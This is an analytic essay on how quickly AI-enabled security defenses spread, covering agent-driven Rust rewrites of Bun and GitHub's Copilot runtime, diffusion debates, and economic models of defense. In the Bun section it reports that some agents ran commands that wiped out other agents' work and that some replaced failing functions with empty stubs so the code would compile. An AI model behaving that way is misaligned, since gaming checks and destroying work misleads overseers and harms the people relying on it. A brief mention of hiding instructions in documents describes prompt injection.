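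This explanation fits the cases, but people remember radar and the encrypted web because they worked. Other projects have failed under the same conditions. England's National Programme for IT, which began in 2002, had central authority, large suppliers and billions of pounds of public money to give hospitals shared electronic records. In 2011 the government announced that it was dismantling the program, with many of the records systems undelivered. Including more such projects would make central direction and money look less effective.

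How quickly a protection seems to have spread also depends on the starting date. Counting from when the last obstacle was removed makes the spread look fast. Web encryption took three years counting from the launch of Let's Encrypt, but more than twenty counting from Netscape. Radar took five years from its first demonstration, but about fifty from Hertz's experiments with radio waves.

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions that often occur together. A better study would cover every major internet security standard since the 1990s, including the forgotten ones, and record how far each had spread after ten years. It would have to include DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the system that turns website names into addresses. Engineers have promoted it since the 1990s, and the software is free, but fewer than one in ten .com names use it.

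## Can AI agents do the integration work themselves?

Web encryption spread quickly once a program could request and install certificates automatically. Automation worked because the job was nearly the same on every server. AI agents, which are models that can run programs and edit files over many steps, may be able to automate integration work that differs between organizations.

If AI agents can do the integration work, electrification may be a poor guide to defensive AI. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but an agent can write the software that connects two logging systems, rewrite an old program in a safer language, draft a procedure for locking accounts, and explain that procedure to the night shift. Factories waited years for the benefits of electrification partly because people had to work out the equivalent changes themselves. If AI produces some of its own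 complements, the deployment lag should shrink each time the models improve, contrary to the strong version of the claim.

### Two large rewrites

Rewriting a large program in another language often used to waste a year of work. In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). In 2026, several companies did it with agents writing most of the code.

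One of the programs was Bun, which runs software written in JavaScript and gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Bun kept crashing because of mistakes such as using memory after releasing it, which attackers can sometimes exploit. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most such mistakes before the program can run.

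*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how the port worked. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the answers as a guide. Sumner tried the method on three files before having the agents port all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others saw only the finished change and were told to find what was wrong with it. The first full draft produced about 16,000 errors when the agents tried to turn it into a working program. They fixed these errors and then the failing tests.

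Sumner typed little but supervised a lot. Early on, some agents ran commands that wiped out other agents' work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, some of them replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner caught both problems by reading the agents' output and solved them by rewriting the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

GitHub's rewrite was slower and more cautious because the program was in constant use. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes moving the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent from one programming language, TypeScript, to another, Rust. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, replaced one component at a time. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports 128 separate changes, with automated tests and human review. The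 team shipped 135 releases during the rewrite.

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig, now about 780,000 of Rust | Over 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Human work | One engineer, monitoring on most days | About three weeks of one engineer's time, plus teammates |
| The engineer's estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

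GitHub advertised its Rust rewrite of the Copilot runtime as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, since the engineer, Toub, had teammates who built the parts that let other programs use the runtime and reviewed the work, though nobody read all 800,000 lines.

The estimates in the last row come from the engineers who did the work, whose employers both sell coding agents. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that was not yet public. But the savings are too large for ordinary exaggeration to explain. If Sumner's estimate were three times too high, the port would still have replaced a year of one engineer's work.

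Sumner also says that without agents the team would never have done the rewrite, because it would have meant a year without fixing bugs or security problems. A rewrite like this matters for defense because it can prevent whole categories of flaws that people would otherwise have to find, report and patch one by one. Bun's protection is incomplete, because about 4% of the new Rust code is in sections where the language's usual checks do not fully apply, and Bun still depends on large libraries written in C and C++.

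### What made the rewrites easy to automate

Engineer's Codex points out that a rewrite suits agents because the old program serves as a specification. If the old and new versions respond differently to the same input, something is probably wrong. Bun also had an unusually thorough set of tests, with more than a million checks on each main operating system. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation.

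Those tests were a complementary investment that Bun's developers had already made for other reasons. Mozilla had likewise built its release process before AI found hundreds of flaws in Firefox. A hospital connecting an agent to its network has no comparable tests. It can check whether a login record reaches the right database, but no existing test shows whether the agent was right to lock a surgeon's account at 3 a.m.

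Even the tests at Bun missed some errors. The port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning features that had worked before and then broke, and the team has since fixed them all. In one case, an instruction sat inside a check that Rust removes from the finished product, so the feature worked in the developers' version but failed in the one people used. The agents also copied an old mistake from the Zig code, which real projects could trigger because of another error in the port. The agents were supposed to copy the code faithfully, but this means a rewrite can preserve old mistakes.

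The 11 days also cover only the time until Sumner merged the new code into the main project. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using it 34 days later. On July 8, 55 days after the merge, other users could still get it only as a test release. Some of that time went to 11 rounds of AI security review and fixing the problems they found. The wait for a full release had already lasted five times as long as writing the code, even though the company had strong reasons to hurry.

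*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". The essay calls the idea that a few engineers with AI can modernize a system of several million lines in months dangerously naive. Bun met Microsoft's goal on speed alone, since a million lines at its rate would take about three weeks. But the essay is mostly about old systems in governments and banks. Many of these have few tests, and the people who understood them may have retired. Engineer's Codex notes that agents miss the hidden behavior of old systems.

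Agents have also taken on routine repairs. Bun's team runs a fuzzer around the clock and has it send each bug to Claude, which reproduces the bug and proposes a fix for people to review. This had led to about 15 proposed fixes by July. Microsoft reports a larger trial in .NET, a platform that many businesses' programs run on. Over ten months, a coding agent submitted 878 changes to .NET's core code, and the team accepted 535, or 61%.

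These are software companies changing code they own, with experts available to reject a bad change. Installing a fix on a hospital ward full of machines from different suppliers is a different job, and success at Bun is weak evidence of how well an agent would do it.

Reports of agents working alone also need careful reading. In May 2026 Google said that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google also did not define what counted as human help or say how many attempts had failed. Kapoor and Narayanan still accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

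### The case that diffusion stays slow

Narayanan and Kapoor made the main argument against self-integration in 2025, before either rewrite. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the speed of diffusion depends mostly on things outside the model. Their argument rests mainly on four limits.

The first limit is tacit knowledge, which is what people in an organization know but have never written down. Privacy rules tighten this limit, because an AI company that can't see one hospital's records can't use them to improve its product for the next hospital.

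Errors in integration work also do damage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and losing millions of games harmed nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving better, but each round had to be safe enough for public roads, and the process took more than two decades.

Experiments on people and organizations have limits too. A drug company can't test a thousand doses on a thousand patients to see what happens, and a hospital can't lock half its surgeons out of its computer systems to find the best rule for blocking suspicious logins.

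Finally, institutions have to change how they hire, train, supervise and regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most of these systems still relied on decades-old statistical methods. This is weaker evidence of delay than it looks, because an agency may sensibly keep a simple formula when a complicated one is harder to check and not much more accurate.

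### What the argument got wrong about capability

The essay said that AI excelled at self-contained coding problems but that its effect on real software engineering appeared modest. After the Bun and GitHub rewrites, the second claim is out of date.

The essay also argued that general models had not removed the need to write applications by hand, and gave social media recommendation systems as an example. The code around the model in such a system can run to about a million lines, but the Bun port added just over a million lines in 11 days. The need to write a lot of code is therefore no longer a good reason to expect a long delay, at least when somebody can specify what the code should do.

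The essay has held up better on reliability. It described the gap between what agents can do and what they can do reliably as a major barrier to using them for real tasks. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped write a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. At Bun, Sumner got reliable results from unreliable agents by having them check one another and run a million tests, an approach that works where checking takes little effort.

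The main argument can survive these corrections, since Narayanan and Kapoor meant it to hold however fast AI methods improve. Still, Bun is evidence that tacit knowledge is less of a limit than they suggest. The knowledge of how to turn Bun's Zig code into Rust was tacit until Sumner spent three hours discussing it with Claude, which wrote it down. An agent could do something similar in a hospital by interviewing staff and turning their answers into a procedure. This would be harder than it was for Bun, because Sumner had created Bun himself and most of what else the agents needed to know was in the code. In a hospital, twenty people may each know part of how the network is used, and some of them will disagree.

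Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the thesis, but Narayanan's 2026 version is narrower. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, said the thesis would hold even if AI systems became able to improve themselves. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and gave self-improving AI as an example of what might cause one. However, Narayanan also argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

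In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) again argued, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that human and organizational change would limit the pace more than capability would. They described rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they tested agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

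That distinction explains the rewrites better than a general claim that diffusion takes decades. Deploying a defense also involves both kinds of work. It is easy to verify that two systems exchange data correctly, but harder to verify that a hospital has chosen the right rule for disconnecting a scanner, and the people on the ward may disagree about the rule even after an attack.

### Has AI spread faster than the personal computer?

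Evidence that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study that found this faster spread. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%.

The comparison is less impressive than it seems, because personal computers were expensive and people who bought one usually intended to use it, while trying a chatbot is free and takes a minute. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that, by some measures, generative AI may even have spread more slowly than personal computers did.

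Suppose two hospitals each have 100 staff who work 40 hours a week. In the first, 90 people use a chatbot for ten minutes a week. In the second, ten people use AI for six hours a day. The first hospital has nine times as many users but only 15 hours of use a week, or 0.4% of its working time. The second has 300 hours, or 7.5%. Neither figure shows whether the hospital has reorganized anything. The ten heavy users may be writing the same reports as before and finishing them earlier.

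American figures show similar gaps between the measures. Most of the firms that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed used AI, but Furman guessed that only about a tenth of firms had gained a lot from it. An estimate from August 2024 is that people used AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of their working time. The same study estimated the resulting rise in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used AI.

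The figures for hours are too old to describe 2026, since they come from before agents could work alone for days. Such agents are also making hours a worse measure of how much work AI does. One person watched while 64 copies of Claude rewrote Bun, and a survey of that person's week would have recorded perhaps 40 hours of AI use.

For defense, redesigning the work matters most. A security analyst who asks a chatbot to explain an alert is using AI, but this doesn't make an intruder easier to catch at night unless someone has connected the systems and decided what the agent may do.

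### Which complements agents can supply

Agents can already produce code, tests and documentation. In a hospital, they could write the software that connects its logs, compile a first inventory of its machines, and draft procedures for responding to an attack. Agents can speed up review and training, but people still have to take part. Decisions about access, liability and the authority to act need someone accountable for the result.

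How much agents shorten the deployment lag depends on how much time each kind of work takes. The table shows an invented division of the twelve-month deployment in the earlier hospital example. It assumes that agents do the first kind of work ten times faster and the second twice as fast, and that each stage has to finish before the next begins.

| Work | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
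| Code, tests and documentation | 5 months | 0.5 months |
| Review and training | 4 months | 2 months |
| Decisions about access, liability and authority | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 12 months | 5.5 months |

The lag falls by more than half. If attackers have to wait six to seven months for a capable open-weight model, the hospital is ready slightly before them instead of being exposed for five to six months. Attackers can also use agents to prepare, but on these numbers self-integration helps defenders more, because attackers have less to prepare and so less time to save.

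Further progress would help less and less. If agents did all the coding, review and training instantly, the hospital would still need three months to make its decisions. The strong version of the claim would therefore be true only for the last three of the twelve months of work.

The boundaries between these kinds of work can move. For code, much depends on how well an organization can check the result. Agents could watch an old payroll system for a month, record how it responds to each input, and turn the records into tests for its replacement. That would extend what worked at Bun to systems that never had good tests. The records would not show whether the old system was right, or what it does when it closes the accounts once a year.

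Some companies have already handed part of code review to agents. Sumner read a lot of the new code but mostly checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real mistakes. An organization can test such agents by planting known flaws in the code and counting how many they find. Important security patches probably still need human review, given how often AI-written ones failed in the 1Password study. Agents can also do some of the training, such as teaching a nurse the new login procedure at any hour. But the staff who will have to overrule the system need practice at doing so, and the hospital has to take them off other work for it.

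The decisions are harder to hand over because somebody has to answer for them. Microsoft's .NET team accepted hundreds of changes from an agent while insisting that the team had "full ownership for everything we ship". Sumner had similar authority over Bun and could merge a million lines himself after some final checks. A hospital's security manager usually can't approve a change alone, because the medical staff, the lawyers, the equipment supplier and perhaps a regulator may all have a say. An agent can write each of them an excellent memo, but that doesn't make them meet any sooner.

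Better evidence could speed up those decisions. A hospital might let an agent monitor its network for a month without acting, and record every account it would have locked. Suppose the agent proposes 200 lockouts and staff agree with 197, but the other three would have shut out doctors during emergencies. Managers could then let it lock office accounts by itself and require a phone call before it locks clinical ones. If the next model made no such mistakes, they might widen its authority. The better model would have shortened the wait, even though people still made the decision.

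Contracts could shift liability from hospitals to suppliers. If a supplier agreed to pay for wrongful lockouts, a hospital's lawyers would have fewer liability questions to resolve, and the supplier could offer the same terms to a thousand hospitals. It would want a long record of safe operation first. Each time agents exceed their instructions, organizations have another reason to grant them authority slowly.

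## Will general models deliver defense without dedicated funding?

Even if AI agents do most of the integration work, somebody has to pay for the rest. A hospital has to take nurses off the ward for training, and a volunteer maintainer needs free hours to check patches. Organizations that expect to gain from a defense will pay for some of this themselves. Economic theory suggests they will often spend too little, partly because of how general-purpose technologies develop and partly because a break-in harms people outside the organization.

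### Makers and users who wait for each other

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who defined general-purpose technologies in 1995, argued that markets tend to develop them too little and too late. A better technology encourages users to invent new uses, and new uses encourage the maker to improve the technology. But each side pays the full cost of its own investment and receives only part of the gain.

Suppose the maker of a general model could spend $12 million to improve the model's ability to read the software inside medical devices. Twenty hospital groups would each gain $1 million, or $20 million in all. If the maker can charge each group only half of what the group gains, it would drop the project because the $10 million in revenue wouldn't cover the cost.

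The hospitals face the same problem in reverse. One hospital group could spend $3 million working out how to use the model to protect its infusion pumps. The protection would be worth $2.5 million to the group after paying for the model, and the extra use would bring the maker $1 million in profit. Together they would gain $3.5 million for $3 million, but the group counts only its own $2.5 million, so it has no reason to spend the money. It also ignores the other hospitals, which would benefit if more demand led to a better model.

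The maker could offer the hospital group $600,000 toward the work, and both would gain. But the maker doesn't know which hospitals would have done the work anyway, and nobody knows what an untried use is worth. A large early customer can sometimes solve this problem. In the 1960s the US military and NASA bought integrated circuits when most businesses still found them too expensive, which gave manufacturers a reason to improve them.

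Programmers and offices already pay for general models, so developers will keep improving them whether or not hospitals buy any. But that revenue does not fund the work of deciding who should respond when a model flags an infusion pump. Underinvestment is therefore more likely among users than developers.

### When the harm falls on other people

Suppose a payroll company holds bank details for its clients' employees. A break-in would cost the company $500,000 and everyone else $1 million. The company could reduce the yearly chance of a break-in from 10% to 4% by spending $50,000 a year.

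| Expected yearly cost | Without the protection | With the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins, to the company | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Break-ins, to everyone else | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| The protection itself | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total for the company | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Total for society | $150,000 | $110,000 |

The protection saves society $40,000 a year but costs the company $20,000 more than it saves the company, so a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will reject it. A better model would not change this unless it made the protection cheaper or more effective. If agents cut the yearly cost to $25,000, the company would buy the protection without outside help. The company would also buy it at the original price if attacks doubled and the protection still stopped the same proportion of them, though it might notice the increase only after a break-in.

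The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover gives an idea of how much an attack on one company can harm others. It stopped production for weeks, cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations, according to the German broadcaster DW. More than half of the cost fell on the carmaker and the rest on suppliers and other businesses, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. The carmaker therefore stood to lose about £1 billion itself, so the harm to others cannot fully explain why its protection was inadequate. Companies like Equifax, which hold data about people who are not their customers, probably bear a smaller share of the harm their breaches cause.

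### What it took to spread fuzzing

Fuzzing is a useful test because the tools were powerful and free years before most open-source projects used them. Ding and Le Goues explain how a modern fuzzer works in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*. It starts with a few sample inputs, changes one at random, runs the program on the result and checks for a crash or other error. If the changed input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Over billions of runs, it reaches code deep in the program.

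Somebody first has to write a fuzz target, a short piece of code that turns the fuzzer's random bytes into input the program can process. For a font library, the target might load the bytes as a font. Somebody also has to keep the computers running, discard duplicate reports and fix the bugs. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. OpenSSL protected much of the web but had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

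Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to do much of this work for widely used open-source projects. Developers write the fuzz targets and provide instructions for building their software. Google's computers then test each new version, reduce every failure to a small input that reproduces it, find the code change that introduced it, and check whether the developers' fix works.

Even with free computing, many developers would have had to write the fuzzing targets in their spare time. Google therefore offered eligible projects $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 for integrating fuzzing thoroughly, according to its *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). To earn most of the larger sum, a project had to make fuzzing part of its regular testing and have its targets reach more than 80% of the code.

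| Date | Projects | Results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | Over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them possible security flaws |
| November 2018 | No count | Over 9,000 bugs |
| October 2020 | 316 | 23,907 publicly reported bugs |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | Over 50,000 bugs and 13,000 security flaws found and fixed |

The 2018 figure comes from Google (2018), the 2020 figures from Ding and Le Goues, and the 2025 figures from the service's project page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. Even with free infrastructure and some cash, the service had reached only a little over 300 projects after almost four years. Google chose projects for their importance, so the count understates their significance. But the service still doesn't cover most open-source software.

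Developers fixed most of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found. Ding and Le Goues found that 22% had no verified fix, or 12% excluding bugs that did not reproduce reliably. By contrast, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November 2026. The comparison is skewed in OSS-Fuzz's favor because its developers had volunteered for the reports and had up to four years to fix the bugs. More than half of its bugs were also of kinds that mainly make a program crash, hang or run out of memory. Still, a service that reproduces each bug and checks each fix leaves maintainers with less to do.

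In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use fuzzers as evidence that defenders can adapt to powerful new tools without emergency restrictions on who may have them. Nobody had to ban fuzzers, which supports their claim. But the adaptation depended heavily on one rich company that used open-source software in its own products and so had a commercial reason to pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that such efforts "are not automatic" and require investment and planning.

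Nobody knows how far fuzzing would have spread without Google. The company supplied computers, expertise and money together, and there is no comparison group of similar projects that went without this support.

### General models or purpose-built tools?

The most optimistic view is that general models and ordinary markets will be enough. The best evidence for it is that companies have already fixed many flaws with their own money. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in a month, and Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 in three weeks. The payroll example also shows how cheaper integration can make a subsidy unnecessary. But these companies had staff, control of their own code and a reason to act, so their success is weak evidence of what a rural clinic could do.

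A second view is that general models can deliver defense if somebody pays for the integration. This fits more of the cases. The maintainer of radare2 fixed about 200 flaws in four days once an employer had paid for the time, and the PHP Foundation's new hires worked full time on its emergency fixes. Let's Encrypt, with 13 staff, automated certificates for millions of websites. However, the work always needed more than money. England's program for hospital records had billions of pounds and still failed, and funding does not help when there are no specialists to hire.

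Others argue that defenders need narrow tools built for particular jobs. Fuzzers are good evidence for this because they found tens of thousands of bugs before language models could help. A narrow tool may also need fewer complements. For example, a fuzzer works on a copy of a program and can't lock a surgeon out of the hospital's records, so nobody has to decide when it should be allowed to.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models this advantage mathematically. In the model, a more capable AI system is more productive, but firms also give it wider access to data and more power to act, so a break-in does more damage. The firm chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. If it chooses its security spending well, and potential losses are large enough to justify any such spending, Choi's profit equation implies:

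best level of AI use = capability + readiness + 1 − 2 × √(loss severity × capability)

Suppose a firm's readiness, meaning how well it has adapted its work to AI, is 6 and its loss severity is 4. Its best level of AI use is 4 when capability is 1, falls to 3 when capability is 4, and returns to 4 when capability is 9. A better model can therefore lead a sensible firm to use less AI for a while. If stronger access controls cut loss severity to 1, the best level of use instead rises with capability, from 6 to 7 to 10.

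This result depends on the assumption that firms give more capable systems wider access. Choi cites a survey in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but the survey did not test whether more capable agents received more privileges. In the model, restricted tools that work on limited data add little risk. A hospital could get some of the same benefit by giving a general AI model equally limited access.

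Narrow tools also need installation, local testing and staff, so the history of electrification is not a reason to prefer them simply because they are narrow. A motor designed for lathes was no more useful than any other motor until somebody installed it and moved the lathe. Epic's sepsis tool was built for a single purpose, yet it performed poorly in hospitals that had not checked it on their own patients. Even a perfect detector of attacks on infusion pumps would protect no patients if the hospital had no money to install it and no staff to answer its alarms.

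General models can also supply the complements that narrow tools need. In 2023 Google began using language models to write fuzz targets, which it had been paying developers to do. By November 2024 it had reported 26 new vulnerabilities found this way, including one in OpenSSL. A defender with a limited budget may do best by having a general model set up a narrow tool.

### What each proposal would supply

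Proposals for speeding up defense are easier to compare by asking which missing complement each one provides.

| Proposal | What it supplies | What the defender still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Time | People who can use it |
| Grants for integration | Paid hours | Skilled people to hire |
| Shared security services | Skilled people | Local knowledge and authority |
| Patching duties and liability | A motive | Money and staff |
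| Backup systems and recovery plans | A way to keep working after an attack | Practice in using them |

Developers already give some defenders early access, as in Project Glasswing and the OpenAI program through which Calif audited PHP. A broader approach, called differential access, would give defenders a lead by matching each model's release to its risks. Developers would promote the less dangerous models widely, give vetted defenders controlled access to riskier ones, and reserve the most dangerous for a select few.

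A six-month lead is enough for a software company that needs four months to prepare, but not for a hospital that needs a year. A hospital with nobody to start the work gains nothing from the lead. Differential access can make this problem worse, because developers will want proof that an organization can handle a dangerous model safely, so the clinics with the weakest security would be among the last to qualify. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing and OpenAI's security grants "important but insufficient", and propose AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses.

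Developers could reach weaker organizations by giving model access to the security companies that serve them. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, no small clinic will hire one, but 40 clinics could share one for $5,000 each. CISA has similarly offered American hospitals, schools and utilities free scans of their internet-facing systems. A shared specialist still has to ask each clinic which machines are safe to switch off. Sharing also gives attackers a single target. In 2021 criminals exploited software from Kaseya that IT suppliers used to manage their customers' computers, and locked files at up to 1,500 businesses.

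If courts held the payroll company liable for at least a third of the harm to others, the protection would become worth buying. A subsidy of $20,000 a year would have the same effect, at the taxpayer's expense. But a liable company with few assets can go bankrupt instead of paying, and the threat of a lawsuit may tempt managers to hide a break-in. A duty to patch promptly could work well for a rich supplier that has been neglecting its products, but a volunteer maintainer would be more likely to quit. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on manufacturers and largely spares volunteers.

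Other proposals aim to limit the damage once dangerous capabilities have spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces a chain from a capability's development and spread to its use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the rest by avoiding harmful use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its effects. With a power grid, for example, police cooperation might deter attackers, better detection might stop them, and spare equipment might restore power after an attack.

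Remedies matter especially for organizations that will be slow to build anything else. A hospital that has practiced working from paper records for a week can survive many kinds of attack without AI, including ones nobody has thought of. But it can't recover patient data that criminals have already published.

In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues say that some adaptation happens spontaneously but that it usually benefits from deliberate effort. They give the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, after changes such as seat belts, speed limits and stricter attitudes to drunk driving. The paper offers its framework as a way to think of possible measures and does not estimate how well any would work. Kapoor and Narayanan add that resilience is politically difficult because it requires many agencies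 and local bodies to cooperate, so governments may find it easier to restrict a few AI companies, even if that gains only a few months.

### Should the money go to discovery or repair?

A defender with a budget also has to decide how to divide it. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study this choice for protecting AI systems, such as an assistant that an attacker could mislead by hiding instructions in a document. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds after seeing what it did.

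They first ask whether repeated testing can ever make a system safe. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding each attack that still works. If every discovery leads to a working repair and no repair later fails, the defender has at least a 99% chance of having blocked them all after 1,152 rounds. If only half the repairs work, reaching the same chance takes twice as many rounds. If new kinds of attack keep becoming possible, the defender can eventually block each one but may never have all of them blocked at the same time.

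Defense improves much faster when each repair removes a cause shared by many attacks. Suppose 100 attacks fall into ten equal families, and each round tests one attack at random. Blocking attacks one at a time takes an average of 519 rounds, while blocking a whole family at each discovery takes 29. This is a reason to pay for deeper repairs, such as rewriting a program in a language that prevents memory errors.

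In the second part of the paper, the defender chooses how much to spend on discovery and on repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. If the defender finds the flaw first, the contest ends harmlessly. If the attacker finds it first, the intruder has access until the defender repairs the system. Let D be the defender's discovery rate, R the repair rate after a break-in, and T a measure of how attractive the attack is. T rises with the value of access and the attacker's skill, and falls as searching becomes more expensive. When the attacker responds in the most profitable way:

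chance of a break-in = 1 − √(D × R / T)

If D × R is at least T, the attack is not worthwhile and the attacker gives up. Repair therefore helps prevent break-ins as well as shorten them, because an attacker gains less from brief access. The table uses the paper's illustrative value of 4 for T.

| Discovery rate (D) | Repair rate (R) | Chance of a break-in | Average time with access, counting zero when there is no break-in |
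|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling the discovery rate or the repair rate reduces the chance of a break-in equally, but doubling the repair rate also halves how long each break-in lasts. Cheaper repair does not always make break-ins rarer, because a defender who buys both will respond by buying more repair and less discovery. These changes cancel out in the formula, so break-ins stay as common but end sooner.

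Cheap attacks strengthen the case for repair. If AI halves the cost of searching for a flaw, T doubles, and D × R has to double to keep the attacker away. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, where attacks are very cheap, the best plan puts all the extra money into repair. Under that plan, the attacker's average time with access is 0.30 and the total cost is 4.10, compared with 0.79 and 6.57 when the defender can buy only more discovery.

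These numbers are illustrative, use arbitrary units, and do not come from real attacks. The model also assumes that harm grows steadily with the time an intruder has access. That fits a factory losing production every day, but a thief who copies a database in the first hour has done most of the damage before any repair. The model has only one defender, so an attacker who gives up disappears instead of trying another company.

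For vulnerability-finding, the model's most important assumption is that a defender who finds a flaw first fixes it immediately. "Repair" in the model covers only the response to a break-in, while patching newly found flaws is included in D. If a project finds flaws at a rate of 4 but fixes only a quarter of them in time, its effective D is 1. Spending more on AI discovery would then do little unless patching sped up too.

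The defender in the model also counts only its own losses. Suppose break-ins cost a company 8 per unit of time and everyone else 16, the same proportions as in the payroll example. When the discovery and repair rates both start at 1, the expected loss is 4 for the company and 12 for society. If raising the discovery rate by one costs 2 and raising the repair rate by one costs 6, deterring the attacker costs at least about 5.9. The company does best to buy nothing, although society would save more than twice what the protection costs.
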